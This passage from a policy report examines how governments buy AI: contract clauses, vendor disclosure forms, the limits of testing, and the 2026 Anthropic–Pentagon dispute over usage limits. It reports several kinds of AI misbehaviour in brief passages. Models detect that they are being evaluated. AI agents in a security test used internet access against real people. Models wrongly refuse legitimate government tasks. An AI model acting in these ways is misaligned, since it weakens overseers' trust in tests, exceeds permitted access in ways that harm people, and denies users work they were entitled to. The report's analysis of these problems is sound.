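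The cap makes the risk easier to price, which may keep small vendors in the market, but it also means that decommissioning costs give vendors little reason to be careful. If skipping some tests raised the chance of termination from 1% to 5%, the vendor's expected bill on the $1.3 million order would rise by at most $13,000. A serious testing programme could easily cost more. The vendor would usually worry more about losing the rest of the contract, provided the agency is willing to terminate it.

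### Who answers for the model?

The March draft made the vendor holding the contract responsible for the underlying model developer's compliance with the clause, even if the vendor had only a standard commercial agreement with that developer. Tillipman called this a "David and Goliath problem". A small firm selling a document tool built on Claude, for example, would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance.

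A vendor that gives a false assurance could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from a contractor that makes false claims for payment. Whistleblowers can also bring cases. This threat encourages vendors to be honest if they know how their systems work, but a reseller that cannot inspect the model can only charge more for the risk or leave the market.

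The final clause requires the main contractor to use "best efforts" to check its AI subcontractors, and applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. The contractor can show compliance through written assurances from subcontractors and records of its own checks. It must report a material violation within 72 hours. These duties are easy to audit and reward good record-keeping, but compliance is weaker evidence of security, because a subcontractor can sign an assurance without improving anything.

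GSA also changed how the clause treats openly published models. Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The PSC (2026), a contractors' association, said vendors could not realistically pass duties on to the developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Such a developer may not know the government uses its model.

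In the final text, contractors need not pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose code, weights and training data are all public. The exception does not cover models for which only the weights are public. This distinction makes some sense for security, since outsiders can look for tampering in public data and code. But few agencies could search a large model's training data thoroughly, and an open-weight model may be more secure in practice if the agency runs it on its own computers.

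### How critics received it

GSA removed most mentions of the unbiased AI principles from the final clause. Vendors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty. Tillipman responded to the removal with "Hallelujah" because she considered the principles unworkable both technically and as contract terms (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

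Civil-liberties groups were relieved but still had concerns. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology expected the shorter version to do much less harm, though he thought an administration with a political agenda could still use it to pressure vendors. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still keep technology companies out of the government market.

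GSA replied that it had worked closely with commenters and used their suggestions to cut duplicate compliance work, clarify contractors' duties and make the clause more workable for commercial companies. The drafts largely support this account. GSA dropped or narrowed many of the terms that critics attacked, and it adopted, almost question for question, a definition that Tillipman had proposed.

Tillipman's definition covers what a vendor can learn from the government's use of AI, apart from the documents officials upload. For instance, a sudden rise in questions about one disability might reveal that an agency is planning a review. *The Most Important Phrase in GSA's Revised AI Clause Has No Definition* (Tillipman, 2026) pointed out that the June draft protected such information without defining it. The vendor would decide which records to protect, inside its own systems, and would not have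 to record the decision. The government could ask for existing documents, but Tillipman argued that no one would request records of something they did not know had happened.

The final definition covers records that exist because the government used the model and that either reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. This test makes the confidentiality duty clearer to both sides, though an auditor would still need the vendor's records to check compliance.

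The comments focused on data, neutrality and the cost of compliance. Vendors and advocacy groups had the most to lose on these subjects, and GSA made most of its changes there. In the reported objections, no one asked GSA to require more evidence that a system resists misuse or stays within its bounds.

### California, Europe, Britain and Canada

California has considered asking vendors about misuse more directly. In March 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state departments to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Vendors would explain their policies and safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. The order itself did not add a condition to any contract. A certification would let the state penalise a vendor for lying about its safeguards, but a vendor could describe weak safeguards honestly and still comply.

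The European Union relies more on general regulation. Its AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for benefits. That category would include a chatbot that recommends refusing a claim, but probably not one that only explains the rules. Vendors of high-risk systems must manage foreseeable risks, including misuse, and test and document the systems' accuracy and security.

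Public bodies that use these systems must themselves assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, register their use of it, and assess its effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. These duties are easier to meet when the vendor supplies good documentation, which makes such vendors more attractive to buy from. But in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules for this group of high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

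Public buyers can ask for much of the same protection sooner by using the EU's model contract clauses for AI. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published the current version in March 2025, with a full set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for others. The full set covers risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and security, and gives the buyer audit rights. The clauses are voluntary, so they bind a vendor only if the buyer includes them.

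The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against deliberate attacks, regardless of who buys them. This requirement may improve the safety of the models governments buy, but it does not give purchasing officials the right to see the test results.

Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies choose the "most advantageous" tender, which leaves them free to pay more for safety. For most contracts above £5 million, they must set at least three performance indicators and publish the results at least once a year. Buyers choose the indicators, so they could measure wrong answers and security incidents, or only response time, downtime and user satisfaction.

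British guidance on AI in procurement, also from February 2025, is mainly about disclosure. It suggests asking bidders whether they used AI to write their bids and whether they will use it to deliver the service. Central government departments must separately publish records of algorithmic tools that influence decisions or deal directly with the public. A department therefore needs its vendor to explain how a tool works, but not to prove that it works well.

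Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases its requirements on the decision a system will help make. A federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels according to its likely effects. Systems at higher levels need more outside review, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision. Departments must test for unintended bias and publish the assessment. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave older systems a year to comply.

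Under the Canadian directive, a department that buys a proprietary system must also keep the right to access and test it if an audit or investigation requires this. This gives the vendor some reason to take care after winning the contract, since an investigator might examine the version that produced a wrong decision. The requirement does not cover a chatbot that plays no part in official decisions.

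The table lists what these rules require for each safety property, and what evidence a vendor must produce to win or keep a contract.

| Safety property | Main requirements | Evidence required from the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability for the people affected | US agencies test high-impact systems before use. GSA requires reasonable efforts at accuracy. Canada requires bias tests for systems that help make decisions. | Descriptions of the model and, on request, existing test documents. No US rule sets a minimum score. |
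| Security | US rules limit the use of government data. GSA's clause adds checks on subcontractors and foreign control. | Subcontractors' written assurances, records of checks, and notice of violations within 72 hours. |
| Resistance to misuse | GSA requires notice of weaker guardrails and may test for safety. OMB requires the vendor's acceptable-use policy. | **None on how well safeguards work.** The EU's duties for high-risk systems are due in December 2027. |
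| Behaviour within intended bounds | GSA requires notice of weaker behavioural constraints. Canada requires human decisions at its top two impact levels. | **None.** The EU's duties on logs and human oversight are due in December 2027. |

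## Can public buyers tell a safer AI system from a less safe one?

Most of these rules rely on vendors to describe their systems, which favours safety only if the descriptions are informative and officials can interpret them. American local governments have tested both conditions. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* recounts that AI companies were hesitant to answer when the city asked them in 2023 about privacy and their use of data. Staff in other governments had the same complaint, and about 50 agencies met that November to work on it. Their group, the GovAI Coalition, has since grown to more than 600 public bodies.

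The coalition's AI FactSheet is a form with 23 open questions about what a system does, what data its developer trained it on and how well it performs. The City of San José presents it as the "nutrition facts" of an AI system, with enough technical detail for an agency to evaluate the product. The coalition keeps a searchable public registry of the forms, but it mainly checks that they are complete and leaves each government to judge the answers.

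### What vendors disclose

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets for AI systems on sale to American local governments. Two researchers who specialise in AI governance and evaluation scored each form separately, using a published rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, then settled disagreements through discussion. A score of 1 meant little or no relevant information, and a 3 meant substantive information. The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, so a dangerous system with thorough documentation could score well.

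Vendors were best at explaining what their systems were for, with 16 of the 39 forms getting the top score for this. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. One vendor said only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another mentioned "tens of thousands of images" without describing them. Many vendors left the question about responsible AI blank, gave a broken link or said the work was in progress.

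The answers on performance matter most to a buyer who wants a reliable system, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 named a measure, such as accuracy, but gave no number. The numbers that other vendors gave were hard to use. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". An agency could not compare that with a rival's 96%, because one vendor might have asked its chatbot about office hours and the other about appeals. None of the vendors reported results on a public set of test questions. Another vendor reported a 70 to 90% cut in the time staff spent writing reports, which doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

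If buyers treated a missing result as a bad one, vendors with good results would publish them. More than half the forms had no results, so vendors evidently lose little by leaving them out. When a form has no results, a buyer therefore can't tell whether the vendor has bad results, has never run a test, or has good results that it prefers to keep private.

### Why vendors hold back

The researchers also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from government. Many vendors saw the FactSheet as advertising, because a customer searching the registry might read it before anything else about the product. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Some officials were content with this. One said they did not care how the AI worked, only how it solved the problem.

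The same publicity made vendors cautious. Under American public-records laws, a company can often obtain what its competitor has told a government. "Everything's FOIAed," one vendor said, referring to the Freedom of Information Act. Vendors were most protective of their methods, such as the instructions they give a model and the way they adapt it to a task. Concern about competitors explains why vendors withhold methods better than it explains why they withhold results, since a rival learns little from the fact that a chatbot answered 90 of 100 questions correctly. But a vendor may still have a reason to withhold a modest score, because publishing it could make the vendor look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing.

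Many vendors also build their products on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Some suggested that the form offer standard answers for the most common models. That would save time and discourage guessing, but the buyer would learn nothing new about the product. Vendors can still test their own finished products, so not knowing about the underlying model doesn't explain a lack of performance results.

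Kuehnert and colleagues still see value in FactSheets as a way to start a conversation. For example, one vendor wrote that it handled bias through mandatory human review. That answer is too vague to judge, but an official can then ask who reviews the outputs and how often they overrule the system. One official described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the agency not to use the answer against it. TechBetter's *New research*, a summary by one of the paper's co-authors, describes such documents as tools for building trust, not for assessing quality.

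This reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that the forms lack information. The study did not follow purchases to see whether conversations led to better disclosure or safer systems. The researchers also worked with the coalition's leaders and attended its meetings, which gave them unusual access but may have made them more sympathetic to its form. A vendor can also earn an official's trust by being pleasant and responsive, whether or not its system is safe. The paper advises the coalition not to base any quality certification on FactSheets alone.

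### What officials can do with the answers

A follow-up question helps only if the official knows what to ask. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities, mostly technology staff, between December 2023 and June 2024. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for their R-squared value, a measure of how closely a model's predictions match real outcomes, but had no way to tell whether the number was good. When another city bought a chatbot, nobody discussed the risk that it would give false answers.

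Some cities asked vendors to break down their accuracy figures by demographic group, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data, and the vendors refused. Whether a refusal affected the purchase depended on the official's authority. In a city whose policy required an AI review before any purchase, an official rejected a vendor that called basic performance information proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could not block a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed the city's own standards, so vendors there had little to lose by refusing.

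Openness about a system's weaknesses could make it safer in use. One company told a city that its autonomous drones were less accurate in certain places, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of those places.

Checklists can supply questions that an inexperienced official would miss, but *AI Procurement Checklists* (Zick, Kortz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that they work as reminders for experts. Similarly, a flight checklist helps a pilot but would not enable a passenger to fly the plane. The paper examines Canada's directive on automated decisions and the World Economic Forum's *AI Procurement in a Box*, which officials had tried in Brazil. It also draws on conversations with officials from Canada, Brazil and Singapore.

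A Harvard research group looked for ways a vendor could exploit an inexperienced buyer by complying with the Forum's checklist while defeating its purpose. A vendor could avoid explaining its model by saying it was too complex, even if a simple model would have been equally accurate. A vendor selling a system to set vaccination priorities could list the age, sex and race of the patients in its training data, but leave out how many had weak immune systems. An official checking for demographic information would find it and stop checking.

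A vendor might respond to the bias test in Canada's directive by showing that its system is equally accurate for all groups. Zick and colleagues explain why this is not enough. For example, a system that advises on benefit claims could be 90% accurate for both older and younger claimants, making 100 mistakes per 1,000 claimants in each group. If 80 of the mistakes about older claimants are wrongful refusals, but only 20 of those about younger claimants are, the system wrongly refuses four times as many older people. The remaining mistakes are payments to people who did not qualify. An official working from a checklist might not ask for the two kinds of error separately, as a statistician would.

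Officials at all five federal agencies that spoke to GAO reported that they, too, were short of technical experts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, officials working on a system to speed up veterans' benefits struggled to choose criteria for judging the offers. Officials cannot write a scoring rule that rewards safety if they do not know which features make a system safer.

Some of the governments that Zick and colleagues consulted had set up expert units to help with AI purchases. These units had to work hard to persuade other departments to consult them. They had time for this because they saw only a few AI systems a year, but that number would rise if departments began to buy AI routinely.

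### Purchases that skip the questions

Officials may never get to ask about safety, because cities acquire much of their AI without a tender. In 2018 the public learned that police in New Orleans had been using Palantir's software to predict crime. The company had donated it, so the city's usual checks did not apply. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that key officials and council members did not know about the arrangement.

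Governments also acquire AI in more ordinary ways. An employee can sign up for a free service or buy a cheap one with a government purchasing card. Cities also adopt other governments' contracts and receive AI through updates to software they already use. Some vendors refused to let cities turn the new features off.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities through routes like these. Their interviews covered only seven cities and leaned towards large ones, so they cannot establish the share. But the finding matters even if the true share is much lower, because FactSheets and special contract clauses mostly apply to formal tenders.

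Cities exempt small purchases because they use price as a rough guide to risk. Price is a tolerable guide for vehicles or building work, where expensive mistakes usually come from expensive contracts, but it is a poor guide for AI. For example, one city employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without requiring people's consent, which could have exposed residents' information to the vendor.

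Zick and colleagues found similar gaps. One city used cameras and AI to study parking in a neighbourhood with a history of heavy policing, and the contract was small enough to avoid a full review. Another government bought software to manage welfare cases without expecting it to contain AI, so nobody applied the AI rules. The software used AI to decide which cases staff would handle first. In Brazil, the government builds most of its AI itself, so a purchasing checklist does not apply to most of it.

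Three of the seven American cities responded by creating an AI review separate from purchasing. These reviews could also cover free tools, but they depend on staff reporting what they want to use. One city was fairly confident of catching nearly everything because all its technology requests went through a single online system. In a city where the police and the schools buy their own software, reviewers may hear about a tool only after people have started using it.

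### What a test can reveal

An agency that tests a system itself does not have to rely on the vendor's description. But city employees often could not test a system before buying it, because vendors kept it behind a paywall until the city had signed a contract.

Testing works fairly well for common mistakes, and an agency that handles claims every day already has staff who can write the questions and mark the answers. In the earlier tender for a benefits chatbot, Vendor A answered 90 of 100 questions correctly and Vendor B answered 96. That gap could be due to chance, since two chatbots that are each right 93% of the time would differ by six or more answers about one time in eight, if their mistakes are independent. With 1,000 questions, a gap of six percentage points would almost never arise by chance.

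Rare failures are much harder to find. Suppose the chatbot reveals another claimant's details once in every 10,000 questions. At 200,000 questions a year, that is 20 leaks a year. The table shows the agency's chance of seeing at least one leak if it tests the chatbot on a random sample of ordinary questions.

| Questions in the test | Chance of seeing a leak |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
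| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

If a rival chatbot leaks twice as often and the agency puts 1,000 questions to each, there is about a three in four chance that neither will leak and the agency will see no difference between them. Even if a chatbot leaks nothing in 1,000 questions, the agency can rule out only leak rates above about one in 330, at the usual 95% confidence level. A chatbot with that leak rate would leak about 600 times a year.

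Zick and colleagues point out that a system can also work well for most people but consistently fail a small group. If 2% of questions come from people with foreign pensions and the chatbot gets half of those wrong, its score on a random test falls by only one percentage point, but it gives those people 2,000 wrong answers a year. A caseworker who knows that foreign pensions cause trouble can add more questions about them to the test, so experience with benefits may be as useful here as experience with AI.

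Experts in misuse find failures faster than random questioning does, because they look for a system's weak points. But finding failures takes more work as safeguards improve. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, needed minutes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting round a model's safety rules, in one generation of models and several hours in the next, according to the government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. An untrained official who spent an afternoon trying to break a model from each generation might well fail with both and conclude that they were equally safe.

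The city employees had no standard benchmarks (shared sets of test questions) for public services. A shared benchmark would make vendors' results comparable, but vendors could train their systems on it. If a chatbot gets 98% of the published questions right but only 88% of similar unpublished ones, its vendor has probably tuned it to the benchmark. But the unpublished questions may not stay secret for long, because a vendor that runs the chatbot on its own servers can record them during the test.

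Some recent models can also often detect that they are being evaluated, according to AISI tests cited in *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a system will behave in ordinary use.

Test results can go out of date even if the vendor does not change the model. Zick and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for tumours in scans. If doctors start screening people at a younger age, the system will receive images unlike those it learned from, and it may become less accurate. Repeating the test would reveal this, but the agency may have no right to require it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get an AI planning tool in time for its deadlines. Its officials told GAO that the contract's terms did not allow them to require the vendor to test the tool after the award.

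Cities often had to do this testing themselves. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system was still effective, but the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so staff devised their own measures. Some officials liked the independence, because a vendor has little reason to report bad results. Others thought testing was the vendor's job, or doubted that they had the time and skill to do it.

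Some safeguards are easier to check than a system's behaviour. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, suggest writing these safeguards into the tender and testing them before the buyer accepts the system. A tender might require that caseworkers can override every recommendation, and that the system logs both the recommendation and the final decision. An agency could check both requirements in a day by having caseworkers process invented claims.

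These features help keep a system within its intended bounds, but only if people use them. An override button is of little use to a caseworker who has two minutes for each claim, and people tend to rely too much on a computer's advice even when they have time to question it. The paper is a proposal and does not include a trial on real purchases.

A vendor's service after the purchase may matter more than anything a buyer can test beforehand. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said results depended more on the quality of the vendor's service than on its algorithms. An agency could learn about that service from others that had used it, but GAO found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, along with GSA, did not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases. All four agreed to start. Biometric Update's *GAO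 warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* cites a suicide-prevention tool that Veterans Affairs retired in January 2023 because it had not improved enough, which would have been useful for another agency considering a similar tool to know.

### A city office and a national institute

Five of the seven cities could not build their own AI systems. One purchasing specialist told the researchers, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," and added that if she couldn't protect the city from them, she wasn't doing her job. AISI, by contrast, studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

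A city could not sensibly attempt some of this testing on its own, because even AISI has found it difficult to do safely. During one of AISI's hacking tests in 2026, AI agents used their internet access to act against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of its work, as described in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

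National institutes therefore have their greatest advantage in testing for misuse and unauthorised actions, the two areas where American purchasing rules require the least evidence from vendors. The institutes' results could supply much of the missing evidence if they reached purchasing officials in a usable form.

At present, the test results seem to go mainly to people other than public buyers. The British government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes AISI using its findings to help AI companies strengthen their safeguards, and working closely with cybersecurity and defence agencies. This can make a model safer for every customer, but it does not help a city choose between two models. Purchasing officials can read AISI's public report, but the government says it is not intended to make policy recommendations. The report describes trends across the industry,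 while an official comparing two bids needs results for those two products.

AISI publishes some of its testing software and released more in June 2026, which could help a large agency with its own engineers. A small city would still need someone to choose the tests and interpret the results. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, plans to test commercial systems with other agencies and develop methods those agencies can use themselves. GSA holds monthly meetings where federal staff learn about AI products and policy. These meetings could be used to share the centre's findings, though GAO does not report that this has happened.

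An institute's result would also cover only part of what an agency buys. The benefits chatbot combines a model with the vendor's instructions, its filters and a connection to claimants' files. A model that resists attack in a laboratory could still reveal a claimant's medical history if the vendor set up that connection carelessly, and only a test of the finished chatbot would show the flaw.

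## What happened when an AI company refused to drop its usage limits?

In early 2026 the US government tried to stop all federal use of Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The dispute was over one safety property, resistance to misuse, and Anthropic wanted to restrict the buyer's own use.

### From supplier to supply-chain risk

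American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its terms for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself.

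That autumn the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor. In his AI strategy, he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts within 180 days. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy left out the ethical use of AI, though it did not explicitly end the Pentagon's long-standing preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Hegseth also announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

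The Pentagon then grew more distrustful because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, took this as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

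On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept "all lawful uses". If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would let the Pentagon bar the company from its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. A day later Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

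### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Tillipman explained that the contract language OpenAI published allows "any lawful use" but ties that permission to existing legal authorities. OpenAI also kept its models on cloud servers, with its own safety systems in place.

A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced amendments to the contract. Under them, the Pentagon would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use it without a further amendment.

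Amodei told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the work, but the companies' positions did differ. Anthropic wanted to forbid some legal uses, while OpenAI's terms mostly rely on the law to set the limits. The word "intentionally" in those terms could also exempt information about Americans that an analyst gathers by accident.

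### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. A federal court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the designation made under the older law, section 3252. Congress required disputes under the newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
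|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | The first two, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Ruling on free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic for its views | The government acted because of a contract term |

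#### San Francisco

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them in August. She held that section 3252 applies to covert acts such as planting malicious code, not to a company openly insisting on a contract term.

The Pentagon had first warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version. It conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and the only difference it could point to was that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

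The government had also failed to follow required procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures, but Lin found no sign that he had. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was also negotiating the contract. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome.

Lin also ruled against Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The government admitted that it had no legal basis for Hegseth's order. But Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

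#### Washington

The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They read the definition to mean that a company can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. Katsas wrote that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority did not think it mattered that Anthropic has no remote switch, because the company trains restrictions into each new version of Claude and the Pentagon would eventually need new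 versions.

The majority added that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin examined one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that government users can run into unwanted refusals, but it is weak evidence about the version Anthropic supplied to the Pentagon.

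Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must refer to deliberate subversion because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

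Both rulings on the designations could be correct because the laws differ. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

#### Was it punishment for speech?

The rulings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's argument, which relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the Pentagon gave it work during that time. Even after Amodei published a long essay in January on the dangers of AI weapons, the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

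Lin pointed out that Anthropic's usage limits were as old as its advocacy, and that neither had troubled the Pentagon before. The change by late February was that the argument had become public. In his assessment, Michael gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk, and Hegseth attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" in his announcement.

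The timing supports the majority's view, since Hegseth set out his threat on 24 February and carried it out when the deadline passed. But the response was broader than a contract dispute with the Pentagon would explain, which supports Lin's view. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to stop using Claude, and a company that makes parts for tanks could not buy it for its accountants. The courts also differed on who had the burden of proof. Once Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have done the same without that speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

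#### The petition for rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request.

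In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own statements described a different kind of threat. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it.

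### Who should decide which uses are allowed?

The Pentagon argues first from democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither can vote out Anthropic's management. It also argues that if each vendor set its own limits, officers would have to remember which model they could use for which task, and a company could change its limits at the next contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a fellow of the America First Policy Institute who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon objected to a vendor of essential technology keeping control over lawful military uses.

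The second part of the argument is about safety. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. An officer trying to stop an incoming missile has no time for that call. A model that refuses by itself could be worse, because nobody would know in advance when it would refuse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

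Suppose a model's safeguards cause it to wrongly refuse one request in 2,000. That is a low rate for an office assistant, but a military operation that makes 500 requests would have about a 22% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. If the refused request is to translate an enemy's order, soldiers could die as a result.

Anthropic's argument also has two parts, one for each limit. On autonomous weapons, the company said that Claude was not reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes". If a weapon misidentifies one object in 1,000 and scans 10,000 objects, it will attack about ten wrong targets unless a person checks them first. A person who catches nine errors in ten would reduce that to about one.

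On surveillance, Anthropic argued that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible. An official might lawfully read one citizen's public posts, but this takes enough time that the official would need a reason to do it. A model could read everyone's posts and compile a file on each person. Allowing "any lawful use" therefore offers little protection where lawmakers assumed that such work would be too slow to do.

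Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and Anthropic did not claim a right to keep the contract. The company complained that the government went much further than switching vendors, and that it did so to punish a critic. Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude endangered national security.

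Both sides' safety arguments assume that the model is unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying at the May hearing, "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable." The Pentagon worried most about a model that fails to act, and Anthropic about a model that acts wrongly. Other models can fail in both ways too, so replacing Anthropic does not remove the danger the Pentagon described. Keeping a second model on standby, or testing how often each model refuses real military requests, would address it more directly.

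The democratic argument is stronger for surveillance than for weapons, because a vendor has no special knowledge of whether the government should be allowed to compile files on citizens, which is a political question. The developer may know more than the buyer about whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer, since that is partly a technical question. But the buyer can test such a claim, so even for weapons, Anthropic's expertise is a better reason for a warning than for a permanent veto.

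### Did the dispute favour vendors with looser limits?

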